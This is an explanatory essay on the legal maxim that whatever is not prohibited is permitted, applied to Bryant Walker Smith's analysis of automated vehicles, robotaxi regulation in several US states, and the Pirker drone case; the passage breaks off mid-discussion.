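# "Whatever is not prohibited is permitted" and the legality of deploying novel AI

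## What does "whatever is not prohibited is permitted" mean in law?

"Whatever is not prohibited is permitted" is a maxim of liberal legal systems, especially common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, where much of the law comes from judges' decisions. It means that private conduct is lawful unless some law forbids it, which is known as the presumption of legality. A private person therefore needs no legal authority to act, and anyone who wants to punish the act has to find a law against it. Lawyers invoke the maxim for new technologies because an invention often arrives before any law mentions it. Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor, started from this presumption in 2012 when he argued that automated vehicles, which a computer can steer, brake and accelerate without real-time human input, were probably already legal in the United States.

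Suppose a firm puts a delivery robot on the pavement of a town that has no rule about robots. Under the presumption of legality, the firm commits no offence by running the robot, and no court may fine the firm for it. The presumption gives the firm little else. Pedestrians do not have to make way for the robot, and lawmakers can ban it next month. If it knocks a pensioner over, she can sue for negligence, because the duty to take reasonable care applies to anyone who runs a machine in public.

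The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld defined the relevant terms in a 1913 essay. A person has a claim-right when somebody else owes her a duty. She has a liberty, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", when she has no duty to refrain from acting. Hohfeld borrowed an example in which the owners of a shrimp salad tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but don't promise to keep out of his way. The guest wrongs nobody if he eats the salad, and the owners don't wrong him if they take it away. The robot firm is in the guest's position. A pedestrian who refuses to step aside breaches no duty to the firm. A pedestrian who destroys the robot does, but only because the firm owns it. An immunity would protect the firm against a ban next month, because Hohfeld used that term for cases where nobody else has the power to change one's legal position. Constitutions create some immunities, such as those for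 speech and religion, but the maxim doesn't create any.

### From the French Declaration to the criminal courts

The *Declaration of the Rights of Man and the Citizen*, which France's National Assembly adopted in 1789, contains the best-known early version. Under article 5, "No action may be prevented that is not forbidden by law", and nobody may be forced to do what the law does not order. This gives the citizen a claim-right as well as a Hohfeldian liberty, because officials who may not prevent a lawful act have a duty to let it happen. The article also allows the legislature to forbid only actions harmful to society. On that wording, a mayor who impounded the robot on a hunch would break the law, and a legislature that banned it merely for its appearance would arguably exceed its powers. The English maxim by itself does not limit Parliament in this way.

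The maxim is strongest in criminal law, where it has a Latin form, *nullum crimen sine lege* (no crime without law). The law must have made the conduct an offence, in reasonably clear terms, before the defendant acted. Courts may not extend an offence to similar conduct, so a statute against cycling on the pavement does not cover a delivery robot, even if the robot is just as dangerous to pedestrians.

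Smith's favoured quotation for the maxim comes from Judge Kleinfeld's dissent in an American case about this strict reading of criminal statutes. The FBI had searched Micah Gourde's home computer because he had subscribed for more than two months, at $19.95 a month, to a website that displayed child pornography. McKeown (2006), in *United States v. J Gourde*, held for the majority of an eleven-judge federal appeals court that the subscription made it fairly probable that he had downloaded illegal images, which was enough for a warrant. The statutes punished people who shipped, received, distributed or possessed such images. Kleinfeld read them as not punishing people who only looked, so a subscriber could avoid prison by looking without downloading. He gave the maxim as a reason why courts read criminal statutes strictly, and wrote that no principle was "more essential to liberty, or more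 deeply imbued in our law".

Kleinfeld's dissent is not binding, but the majority did not dispute the principle. The judges disagreed about what a magistrate may infer from a subscription. Kleinfeld could cite a 1948 Supreme Court decision, *Kordel v. United States*, in support of strict reading, and that decision is better authority than his dissent.

Common-law judges have not always followed the rule. In 1961 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld a man's conviction for "conspiracy to corrupt public morals" after he published a directory of prostitutes. No statute contained such an offence, and many lawyers doubted that it existed. About a decade later, the Lords said they had no power to create new crimes.

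### Citizens and public bodies

The English judge Sir Robert Megarry applied the maxim in the state's favour in *Malone v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis (No 2)* (1979). James Malone, an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned in court that the authorities had intercepted his telephone calls. No statute or judge-made rule gave them a power to tap, so Malone argued that the tapping was unlawful. Megarry disagreed because the Post Office had tapped the line on its own premises, without trespassing on Malone's property, and he could find no right of privacy or confidentiality that the tapping infringed. He held that the tapping therefore needed no authority and was lawful "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful", in a passage that the European Court of Human Rights later reproduced in *Malone v. The United Kingdom*.

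Megarry was uneasy about the result. He limited his decision to tapping done by the Post Office, under a Home Secretary's warrant, to help the police deal with crime. He declined to create a new right because, he said, courts do not legislate in a new field, and he added that the subject "cries out for legislation". The government decided in 1980 not to legislate. Malone took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *Malone v The United Kingdom* (1984) that English law left the limits of official discretion too unclear to give citizens the minimum protection that the rule of law requires. Parliament passed an interception statute the next year. The legal commentator David Allen Green (2023) finds the proposition attractive but thinks the case exposed an ugly implication, that the state could also do as it wished to people unless a law stopped it.

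Sir John Laws gave what became the standard answer in a 1994 case about stag hunting. Laws held that a private person may do anything the law does not prohibit, but that for a public body the rule is the opposite, and "any action taken must be justified by positive law". Underhill (2007) reproduces the passage in *Shrewsbury & Atcham Borough Council v Secretary of State*. Somerset County Council had voted 26 to 22 to ban hunting with hounds on a common it owned, mainly because the majority thought hunting cruel. A private landowner could have imposed the same ban for any reason or none. Tan (1994), in *Ethics not a basis for local authority to ban hunting*, reported that Laws quashed the council's ban because its statutory power let it consider the proper management of the land but not the morality of hunting. The council lost its appeal, but the judges disagreed about the reasons. According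 to the summary in Casemine's *R v. Somerset CC Ex p. Fewings (Quantock Staghounds)*, one of the three thought councillors could properly weigh cruelty, and the court left open the possibility of a similar ban on better grounds.

Like Somerset, the council in the town with the delivery robot needs a legal power to ban the robot, whereas the firm needs none to run it. Since 2011 English councils have had a "general power of competence", which lets them do what an individual may do. This softens Laws's rule but does not help the council much here, because no individual can fine a stranger for using the pavement. A council that wants to do so must still find a specific power.

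The contrast is less clear for central government, because ministers act for the Crown, which no statute created. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed the health department to keep a list of people it considered unsuitable to work with children, without statutory authority, because a private person could have kept such a list. Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the "third source"* (2013) defends this "third source" of authority, beside statute and the Crown's special prerogative powers, provided the government breaks no law, infringes no right and stays out of areas that a statute already governs. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013) rejected the wider idea, then held in the Treasury, that ministers can do anything a natural person can do. The committee pointed out that ministers may not act irrationally with public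 money, although individuals may with their own. Laws's rule therefore seems right wherever officials coerce people or invade their rights, but too strict where they sign a contract or publish a leaflet.

### Weak and strong permission

So far "permitted" has carried two meanings, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act has weak permission if no rule forbids it. It has strong permission if a rule also expressly allows or protects it, which normally means that an authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. Stoica, in *Is everything which is not forbidden allowed* (2020), follows von Wright in discussing the maxim in private law and its reverse in public law.

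Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, two Argentine legal philosophers, worked out the consequences in *Normative Systems* (1971). Let S be all the norms of a legal system together with everything that follows from them logically. The maxim then has two readings:

- Weak: if S contains no norm forbidding an act, then S contains no norm forbidding that act.
- Strong: if S contains no norm forbidding an act, then S contains a norm permitting that act.

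The weak reading is a tautology. It holds for every legal system, even a tyranny, so it cannot be what people praise when they call the maxim a bulwark of liberty. The strong reading is a substantive claim about S, and it is false if S has a gap, meaning an act that no norm forbids and no norm permits. Lawmakers can make it true by adding a closing rule, a norm that permits whatever the other norms do not forbid. Article 5 of the French Declaration works as a closing rule, and so does "no crime without law" for criminal punishment. When common lawyers invoke the maxim in court, they usually mean a closing rule that bars judges and officials from imposing a penalty unless they can point to the law that the defendant broke.

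The firm with the robot has weak permission and is also protected by the criminal-law closing rule. It would have strong permission if the national legislature passed an act allowing delivery robots on pavements. The difference would matter if the council tried to ban the robots, because the council would then have to contend with a statute that permits them.

Joseph Raz disputed part of this picture in an essay on legal gaps, reprinted in *The Authority of Law* (1979). In his view, the law's silence leaves no gap, because an act is legally permitted if the law contains no reason against it, even if nobody has enacted a closing rule. He held that gaps arise where a rule's wording is indeterminate, or where two rules conflict and nothing settles which prevails. Some of his disagreement with Alchourrón and Bulygin is about the word "permitted", but inventors mostly run into Raz's kind of gap.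 A real town is likely to have an old rule against "vehicles" on the pavement, and there may be no settled answer to whether a knee-high box on six wheels is a vehicle. The maxim cannot settle the question, since it applies only after somebody has decided that no law prohibits the act.

### The maxim between states

The maxim is harder to apply in international law, because no world legislature can fill gaps in the rules. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule authorising it to do so. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927, on its president's casting vote, that Turkey could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it, because restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed.

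Its successor, the International Court of Justice, did not fully apply that reasoning in its 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion. The Court found no rule that specifically authorised the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and no comprehensive rule against it. A strict *Lotus* approach might have concluded from this that the weapons were lawful. The Court instead advised that their use would generally breach humanitarian law, but that it could not conclude whether use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. On Raz's account, the Court's difficulty came from uncertainty about what the existing rules required and had little to do with the law being silent.

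The dispute resurfaced when the International Court of Justice (2010) advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence "did not violate international law". Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* explains that the Court asked only whether a rule prohibited such declarations, not whether any rule permitted them. Anne Peters, a law professor at Basel, likewise says the Court inferred that there was no violation because no prohibition applied. *Declaration of Judge Simma* calls this "an old, tired view of international law". Simma agreed that no prohibition applied, but he objected to inferring permissibility from that. He argued that international law might be deliberately neutral on a matter, and might tolerate an act without making it lawful in any fuller sense.

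Some international lawyers deny that the Court applied the *Lotus* principle at all, and its formula, "did not violate", literally means only that the declaration was weakly permitted. Simma objected that the UN General Assembly had asked whether the declaration was "in accordance with" international law, which could call for a fuller answer. Similarly, the town has not forbidden the delivery robot, but the firm would mislead its customers if it advertised the robot as approved.

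### Who has to act first

A legislature that does regulate the robot can choose at what stage the law applies. Under after-the-fact liability, the firm puts the robot on the pavement and faces lawsuits, recalls or penalties only once harm or a breach has occurred. Under self-certification, the law sets standards and the maker may sell the robot after declaring that it meets them, as American car makers do with new models. Under prior approval, the robot is unlawful until an authority authorises it, as a new medicine is in most countries. Legislatures often combine these regimes. For example, a car maker that has certified its cars still faces recalls, and patients can sue over an approved drug. The town in the example has after-the-fact liability from the first day because negligence law existed before the robot.

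A requirement for prior approval is compatible with the maxim, even though it reverses the default. For example, a valid rule that nobody may run an automated device on a pavement without a permit would prohibit every such robot, including models not yet designed, and then allow exceptions. Any robot the authority had not permitted would be prohibited. But a firm that ran one without a permit would commit an offence because a law forbids it, as the maxim requires. England imposed a similar restriction on its whole population in March 2020, when emergency regulations forbade people to leave home without a reasonable excuse and listed examples of such excuses. The maxim still applied, but people were permitted to do much less.

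## Why did Bryant Walker Smith conclude that automated vehicles were probably legal?

Around 2012, many American journalists wrote about driverless cars as though the law required prior approval for them. A Wikipedia article described the cars as illegal on most public roads, and a New York Times op-ed called them "illegal in all 50 states". *Notes on Autonomous Cars* quotes an October 2012 Wall Street Journal report that in most states the cars were "neither prohibited nor permitted". Under the presumption of legality, this cannot be literally true, because an act that no rule prohibits already has weak permission. The reporters probably meant that most states had no statute about the cars.

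Bryant Walker Smith, then a fellow at Stanford Law School, suspected that many of these writers had assumed the answer without looking up the law. In November 2012 he published a 98-page working paper on the question, which he later updated for a law journal. Electronic Design's *It's time to clarify autonomous-vehicle laws* described the working paper to engineers. In *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, Smith (2014) asked whether people could lawfully sell automated vehicles and use them on public roads, and found no law that categorically prohibited them.

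Smith's paper opens by asking whether a woman who invents a time machine and travels to the past breaks the law. No legislature has banned time travel, so the trip itself is lawful under the presumption of legality, but she could still break an older law with the machine, for example by landing it on a motorway. For time machines and automated vehicles alike, Smith wrote, "the answer is not an automatic yes or no" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *Will your 'driverless' car ever get a traffic ticket?*). He therefore had to search existing law for any rule that an automated car might break.

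Smith searched an international treaty, federal vehicle rules and the vehicle codes of all fifty states. He left out contract and civil liability, so "legal" in his title does not mean a maker would be safe from lawsuits after a crash.

### The Geneva Convention

The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, in which governments agreed on common rules, requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "at all times ... able to control" it (article 8). In a 2013 blog post with the same title as his paper, Smith called this one of the stronger challenges to the legality of automated vehicles, because the treaty is federal law and no state can repeal it. If article 8 did outlaw automated driving, neither Nevada's legislature nor a federal agency could lawfully authorise it. Congress could, since American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty.

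Smith thought that the research cars of the time complied because article 8 requires only that the driver be *able* to control the vehicle, and a human operator could start the car, stop it or take over at any point. The argument gets weaker as the human does less. Someone asleep in the back seat can hardly control the car "at all times", and an empty car has nobody in it to take over.

Smith's bolder suggestion for the empty car was that a car is essentially under control if it drives at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human driver would, whether its legal driver is a human, a computer or a company. This treats "control" as a description of how the vehicle behaves. A more natural reading is that somebody can change what the vehicle does, and a well-behaved car with nobody in charge would fail that test. The treaty gives Smith some support because it also requires a drover to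 be able to guide his herd, which he does by keeping it within bounds while the animals choose their own steps. However, the drover is present and can turn the herd around.

Germany took a stricter view of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968), which has a similar requirement. In its view, a driver must be a human being. The Vienna Convention does not bind the United States, so an American court could ignore this view, although courts sometimes consider how other countries read similar treaty language. The Vienna parties later amended their treaty so that automated systems can meet the driver requirement under certain conditions. Evidently they did not want to rely on a generous reading of "control". The amendments took effect in 2016 and 2022 and did not change the 1949 treaty.

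Smith predicted that the technology would influence how people interpreted article 8 more than the article would affect the technology's development. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so he seems to have been right in practice, although a court could still disagree with him.

### Federal safety standards

Smith found that the federal safety standards did not generally prohibit automated vehicles or put any special burden on them. Car makers certify their own vehicles to these standards, so an automated car did not need approval from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, before sale. The standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, and an ordinary car with a computer added still has its brakes, lamps and seat belts. The conclusion is less certain for a car without a steering wheel or pedals, because some standards refer to controls that a human driver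 uses.

Smith identified one possible exception, which concerned hazard flashers. Every new car must have them, and the lighting standard defines the unit that switches them on as "driver controlled". An automated car that develops a fault and stops in a traffic lane ought to switch on its flashers. But if the computer does this, the flashers are arguably no longer driver controlled, in which case the car's maker can't truthfully certify that it meets the standard. A rule meant to give drivers a switch might therefore forbid a useful safety feature. NHTSA removed some of the doubt in 2016, when it told General Motors that a car could turn on its own flashers if it had stopped because the driver was unresponsive.

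NHTSA can also force a recall after a car goes on sale if a defect creates an "unreasonable risk" to safety. Smith did not know what that would mean for an automated car. The agency might require only that the car drive as well as a reasonable human, or it might expect more. That uncertainty could cost a manufacturer a great deal of money, but it does not make the first sale illegal.

### State vehicle codes

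The state codes assume that a licensed human drives every car. They typically define a "driver" as a person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle, and they define "operator" in overlapping terms. In an automated car, these definitions might cover the person in the driver's seat, the owner who sent the car out, the company that runs the software, or nobody. Courts in many states have convicted drunk people who were asleep at the wheel of a parked car, reasoning that they were in physical control of it. A court might also find that a drunk woman is in physical control of a car that is driving her home, even if she thinks of herself as a passenger.

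New York's requirement that drivers keep at least one hand on the wheel at all times was particularly awkward for automated vehicles. Smith pointed out that the rule did not require the driver to steer, so she could comply by resting her hand on the wheel while the computer steered. The rule is harder to apply to an empty car. A prosecutor could argue that the car breaks the rule because no hand is on the wheel, and the owner could answer that a rule about drivers' hands does not apply where there is no driver. Smith considered this rule nearly unique to New York. The District of Columbia required "full time and attention" from anyone operating a vehicle, and its council kept that duty when it passed a law on autonomous vehicles.

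Far more states impose general duties on drivers to travel at a reasonable and prudent speed, to keep a proper distance from the vehicle ahead and not to drive an unsafe vehicle. Human drivers make such judgements in real time, and police and courts review them afterwards, if at all. In an automated car, designers make many of these judgements long before the trip. Smith asked how a duty of prudence would apply to those decisions, and who would owe it. He also warned that rules on following distance might restrict platoons, in which computers hold a line of vehicles close together. A police officer who distrusted the technology could perhaps treat any automated car as an unsafe vehicle.

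Smith concluded that the state codes probably did not prohibit automated driving but might complicate it.

### What "probably" covers

The maxim that everything is permitted unless prohibited put the burden on anyone who thought the cars illegal, but Smith still had to interpret article 8 and New York's one-hand rule, which were plausible prohibitions. An American court that read article 8 as Germany read the Vienna text could accept the maxim and still find a car with no human driver illegal. A commentator quoted in Stanford CIS's *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* therefore overstated the maxim's role in taking Smith to have shown that the cars were legal "only because" of it.

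Smith used two cases to show how much courts can differ in interpreting vehicle laws. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the government prosecuted a man for taking a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute covered cars, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which arguably includes an aeroplane. The Supreme Court held that it did not, because in everyday speech "vehicle" suggests something that moves on land. In *People v. Fong* (1993), by contrast, a California court upheld a cyclist's conviction for speeding, even though a bicycle is not a "vehicle" under the state's code.

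*Fong* is less surprising than it sounds, because a separate California provision gives cyclists most of the duties of drivers. Even so, the two cases suggest different outcomes for automated cars. A judge who followed *McBoyle* would hesitate to punish the owner of an empty car as its "driver" unless the statute clearly covered her, but one who thought that traffic rules should bind everyone on the road, whatever the definitions, might convict her. The strict reading of criminal statutes favours the owner, though it helps her less in a dispute over registration or a recall, where she faces no criminal penalty.

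Most drivers never appear before a judge, so much depends on how officials choose to enforce the law. "It comes down to a question of interpretation or enforcement discretion," Smith said in an interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*. He expected a state that supported automated driving to decide that its laws already allowed it, and a resistant state to decide the opposite. A firm could therefore find its vehicles treated as legal in one state and illegal in another with nearly identical laws.

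### Did the first state laws legalise the cars?

Nevada, Florida and California had passed statutes on automated vehicles by the time of Smith's working paper, and the press reported that they had "legalized" the technology. Smith disagreed. If the cars were already legal, these states had mainly regulated them. Nevada required special registration for both the car and its operator. Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither, so Nevada was the more restrictive state despite its famous law in favour of automated vehicles.

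Smith still thought the statutes were useful. They set basic safety requirements and started a discussion, and he noted that "definitely legal" sounds very different from "probably legal". In von Wright's terms, the states gave strong permission to cars that previously had, at best, weak permission. The statutes could not remove the doubt about the Geneva Convention, because a state statute cannot override a treaty. Smith's point also depends on his reading of the older codes, because if an existing rule in Nevada had prohibited automated driving, the new statute would have legalised it.

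Smith made five recommendations that he hoped would increase certainty without premature regulation. Regulators and standards bodies should agree on common definitions. The United States should follow the efforts to amend or reinterpret the Vienna Convention, and NHTSA should announce the likely scope and timing of any new rules. States should analyse how their codes apply to automated vehicles with and without an identifiable human operator. Researchers should study the laws on trucks, buses, taxis and other specialised vehicles. Smith also drafted statutory language for states that wanted to settle the question, and did so again in his *Model State Automated Driving Law* (2017).

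### Forty thousand unclear laws

Hubbard and Starger (2025), two law professors at the University of Baltimore, later carried out the kind of audit Smith had recommended and were much more pessimistic than he was. In *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles*, they estimated that more than 40,000 state laws are unclear or ineffective when applied to automated vehicles. They thought legislatures could repair over 80% of these laws by updating their definitions of "driver" and "operator".

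Hubbard and Starger's research grew out of an audit of Maryland's statutes and regulations that the state's highway agency and the University of Baltimore School of Law launched together (*Law School Partners with State to Investigate Updates to Maryland Laws*). *State Laws Neglect the Needs of Automated Vehicles* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that they examined 70,000 Maryland laws and found 303 that needed reform. They then looked at the use of the words "driver" and "operator" and found another 539, for a total of 842, or about 1.2% of the laws they examined. They argued that Maryland's geography, transport systems and vehicle laws are representative of the country, and concluded that at least 42,100 laws need reform nationwide.

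That figure is exactly Maryland's 842 laws multiplied by fifty, so it is reliable only if Maryland is typical. It would not capture a peculiarity such as New York's one-hand rule, and some states may have far fewer problematic laws than Maryland. The share that new definitions could repair has a firmer basis, at least for Maryland. Hubbard (2026), in *Testimony Regarding House Bill 1295*, told legislators there that more than 680 of the state's laws rely on "driver" or "operator", about 81% of the 842.

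None of this shows that Smith was wrong, because an unclear law is not a prohibition. Smith had anticipated this point in *Autolaw 4.0*, a set of lecture slides, with the heading "Complications, but not prohibitions". One of Hubbard's own examples is a Maryland rule that requires the drivers of vehicles going in opposite directions to pass each other on the right. If an automated car has no driver, it is unclear whether the rule applies to it, but nothing in the rule bans the car. Read strictly, the rule would not apply, and the car would have fewer duties than a human-driven one. Researchers for the National Academies reviewed state codes to find laws that stood in the way of automated driving, and came to think that policymakers also needed to know whether the codes exempted automated vehicles from rules that bind ordinary ones.

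The reply is weaker for some other laws. Maryland requires school bus drivers to meet an age requirement, pass medical examinations and wear seat belts. A driverless bus breaks a state's law if that law requires every school bus to have such a driver, but it may not if the law only sets conditions for whoever drives. Any count of "unclear" laws will probably include some of each kind, and somebody has to read each provision to tell them apart.

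Unclear law can also hold back a lawful technology. Smith wrote of automated vehicles that current law might "discourage their introduction or complicate their operation" (quoted in Legally Sociable's *A summary*, 2013). Hubbard and Starger show how many provisions might do so. A firm that wants to run automated taxis in ten states needs to know not only whether they are legal but also, for example, who must stay at the scene of an accident and who must make sure that a child is wearing a seat belt.

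New definitions would answer many such questions, but a legislature first has to choose who or what counts as the driver. The Regulatory Review reports that some states have named the vehicle's owner or registrant and others the automated driving system. A Georgia bill described in Robohub's *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots* (2017) named the manufacturer. Hubbard and Starger worry that these differences create a patchwork of state laws. They want federal authorities to develop best practices and pay states to adopt them, as those authorities already do for commercial driver licensing. They also considered a single federal code that would displace the state laws, but thought there was too little political will for it.

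When California's governor signed the state's bill in 2012, someone asked Google's co-founder Sergey Brin who would get the ticket if a driverless car ran a red light. According to Electronic Design, Brin replied that "self-driving cars do not run red lights". In Maryland, a bill to authorise fully autonomous vehicles defined the "operator" as the automated driving system. Hubbard objected that hardware and software are not a legal person, so pedestrians cannot sue them and police cannot ticket them. He proposed that a company should have to certify that its vehicle can obey Maryland's traffic laws, and should get the ticket if the vehicle breaks them.

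## What happens when a new AI system is deployed and no rule names it?

Usually the system goes into use, and officials then work out which older rules apply to it. Sometimes they find none. In other cases an old rule is broad enough to cover it. A firm may also find that it cannot operate in practice without a statute, even though the presumption of legality means it does not legally need one.

### Cars without steering wheels

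Federal law forbids making a vehicle for sale, selling it, importing it or introducing it into interstate commerce unless it meets federal safety standards, but this list does not include driving it. Smith therefore argued, in Robohub's *Congress' automated driving bills are both more and less than they seem* (2017), that a developer could run its own fleet within one state without certifying that the vehicles comply. A taxi firm sells rides and keeps its cars, so it might never do any of the prohibited things.

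The argument applies narrowly. A firm that builds robotaxis in California and ships them to Nevada has probably introduced them into interstate commerce. It could instead buy certified cars locally and convert them, but another provision bars manufacturers, repair businesses and some others from disabling safety equipment that the standards require. No court seems to have ruled on Smith's reading, and few investors would fund a factory that relied on it.

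Smith also listed more cautious options. A firm can design its vehicle to comply and then certify it, or ask NHTSA for a more generous interpretation of the standards. An established car maker can put non-complying vehicles on the road for "testing or evaluation". A firm can also apply for an exemption, which Smith called "prospective approval by another name" because the firm has to persuade the agency before it sells anything.

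Amazon-owned Zoox first tried to certify its robotaxi, which has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. According to Korosec's *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis* (2025), Zoox announced in July 2022 that it had certified the robotaxi, and NHTSA began investigating in March 2023 whether the vehicle complied. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025) reports that the agency closed the investigation in August 2025 and gave Zoox an exemption, but only for research and demonstration. Zoox could carry passengers for free but could not yet operate commercially.

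Zoox then applied for a commercial exemption. NHTSA invited public comments on the application until 10 April (NHTSA, 2026), and at the end of July it exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028. *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The eight standards deal with wipers, defrosting, lamps, rear visibility, window glass, brakes and the protection of occupants. None of them is about steering, so the missing steering wheel was apparently less of a legal problem than the missing wipers and brake pedal. The press nevertheless presented the decision as approval for cars without steering wheels.

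NHTSA accepted that Zoox's vehicle was, overall, at least as safe as one that meets every standard. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a pressure group, objected that "there really was no data behind the promises" (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). The exemption lasts two years, and NHTSA kept some control by making it depend on "Operational Authorizations", which the agency can widen as the technology matures. Zoox also needs state and local approval before it may charge for rides.

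### Massachusetts

No company has deployed driverless taxis in Massachusetts, although it is hard to find a law there that forbids them. The Massachusetts Autonomous Vehicles Working Group (2019), a body of officials and legislators, reported that state law neither expressly allowed nor prohibited testing highly automated vehicles with a backup driver. For vehicles without one, it said only that legislative authority "may be necessary".

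The group advised legislators to check several existing provisions for obstacles, including those on licences, vehicle operation and ride-hailing. One provision on its list forbids a person in charge of a vehicle to leave it unattended without stopping the engine and removing the key. A prosecutor could use this rule against a company whose empty robotaxi waits at the kerb for a passenger, though the company could reply that its computer is attending to the car.

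Massachusetts bases its position on Executive Order 572, which Governor Charlie Baker signed in 2016. Under the order, a company needs an agreement with the state transport department, MassDOT, and with every town whose roads it will use. According to MassDOT's *Learn about automated driving systems in Massachusetts*, the company also needs a licensed driver in the vehicle who can take over immediately. MassDOT's *Testing automated driving systems in Massachusetts* says that only the department's approval "will authorize" testing on public roads.

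This claim is odd under the presumption of legality. A governor's order normally directs state officials and cannot create new offences for everyone else unless a statute authorises it. A bold company could therefore have argued that it needed no letter from MassDOT. The working group recommended that MassDOT use its statutory powers to turn the process into regulations, which would have had a firmer legal basis.

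No company appears to have tried this in Massachusetts. MassDOT's *AV update* (2025) named Motional as the only company with a permit and noted that the cars Waymo sent to Boston that summer were mapping the streets under human control. As of February 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had not applied to operate, according to Rock 92.9's *Waymo Urges Massachusetts To Legalize Driverless Cars* (2026). A photograph in Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (2026) shows a person in the driver's seat of a Waymo car in Boston in August.

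Waymo wanted a statute instead. Governor Maura Healey's administration proposed including one in an economic development bill in 2026, but labour leaders rejected the idea in meetings that April and May. Bennett (2026), in *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*, reports that the bill went ahead without the provision and that neither chamber put it back. The *Boston Globe* made the episode public in November. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, writes that the wording "would have legalized" services such as Waymo's. "Legalized" implies that these services are illegal now, an assumption Smith criticised in 2012.

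Even if the services are already legal, a statute would have helped Waymo. It could have settled who counts as the operator of an empty car and overridden the governor's order that a licensed driver sit inside. It would also have made local officials less important. Treffeisen (2026) reports in *Waymo wants to expand into Boston. Massachusetts law isn't ready* that Boston's chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, warned that the cars would soon be unwelcome if every Waymo drove "like a confused out-of-state tourist". A company with only weak permission has to worry about such remarks, because police officers and registry clerks can stop a fleet long before a judge decides whether they were right.

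Legal uncertainty also matters to investors. A robotaxi company has to pay for cars, depots and chargers before it collects a fare, and one adverse ruling could leave them all idle. Karl Iagnemma, who runs Vecna Robotics, told a panel that companies would accept "somewhat burdensome" rules if they were clear, according to Agency Checklists. This helps explain why the industry, which MASSterList calls "deep-pocketed", says it wants regulations. But clear rules could also end the business. Massachusetts legislators are considering one bill that would expressly let driverless cars operate on certain conditions (Massachusetts Legislature) and another, backed by the Teamsters union, that would require a human operator in every automated vehicle (Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025)).

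In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York withdrew a plan for robotaxis outside New York City. The plan would have required the transport commissioner's approval, a $1 million fee and proof of at least $5 million in financial security, according to WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026). Her withdrawal had a clearer legal effect than Healey's, which left the law in doubt. New York officials treat the state's old rule about keeping a hand on the wheel as a prohibition on driverless cars, so on their reading a ban stayed in place. Companies can obtain exemptions for testing but cannot run a commercial service, according to *New York hits the brakes on robotaxi expansion plan*.

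### Texas

Texas also began with no statute on automated vehicles, and companies took advantage of that. Nobody prosecuted Google for sending a car with no steering wheel or pedals through Austin in October 2015, with a blind man, Steve Mahan, as its only passenger.

In 2017 the legislature replaced the absence of a rule with strong permission by allowing automated vehicles to operate without a human inside, provided that they could obey traffic laws and had insurance and a recording device. It also made the owner of the automated driving system the "operator" under traffic law and barred cities from adding their own rules. This ban protects companies from proposals like one in Minneapolis, where the city council has considered making robotaxi firms pay human "safety monitors" to sit in the cars (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

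The Texas legislature reversed the default for commercial driverless services in 2025. Senate Bill 2807 took effect that September, but companies did not need authorisation until late May 2026. They must now have an on-board camera and an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which the department can suspend, restrict or revoke, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). MassDOT's comparison of the states also lists plans for emergency crews, annual data reports and higher minimum liability cover as requirements. Although companies need prior approval, the system is partly self-certification because much of an application consists of the company's own declarations about its vehicles.

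By then, a Waymo car had tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane in March 2026, and another had driven into floodwater in San Antonio in April. Waymo then recalled about 3,500 vehicles. Legislators had passed the act the year before, so these incidents cannot have caused it, but the recall shows that after-the-fact liability already applied alongside the act.

The new framework in Texas, like Nevada's early statute, made the rules "more onerous", a phrase of Smith's quoted in Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*. Arizona, by contrast, still has no permits and no special insurance or reporting requirements, according to MassDOT.

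### Drones and the word "aircraft"

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a foam model aeroplane weighing about five pounds over the University of Virginia to film a promotional video. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alleged that he had flown it through a tunnel containing cars, close to a heliport and straight at a person, who had to duck. It fined him $10,000 under a regulation that was written without camera drones in mind and prohibited operating an "aircraft" in a careless or reckless manner.

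Administrative law judge Patrick Geraghty heard Pirker's challenge, *Huerta v. Pirker*, and dismissed the fine in March 2014. For decades the FAA had only asked model flyers to follow safety guidelines voluntarily. In 2007 it announced that commercial drone flights needed its authority, but it did not adopt that policy through the procedure for making binding rules. Geraghty concluded that no enforceable rule covered Pirker's flight, adding that the FAA could regulate a paper aeroplane if every device used for flight were an aircraft.

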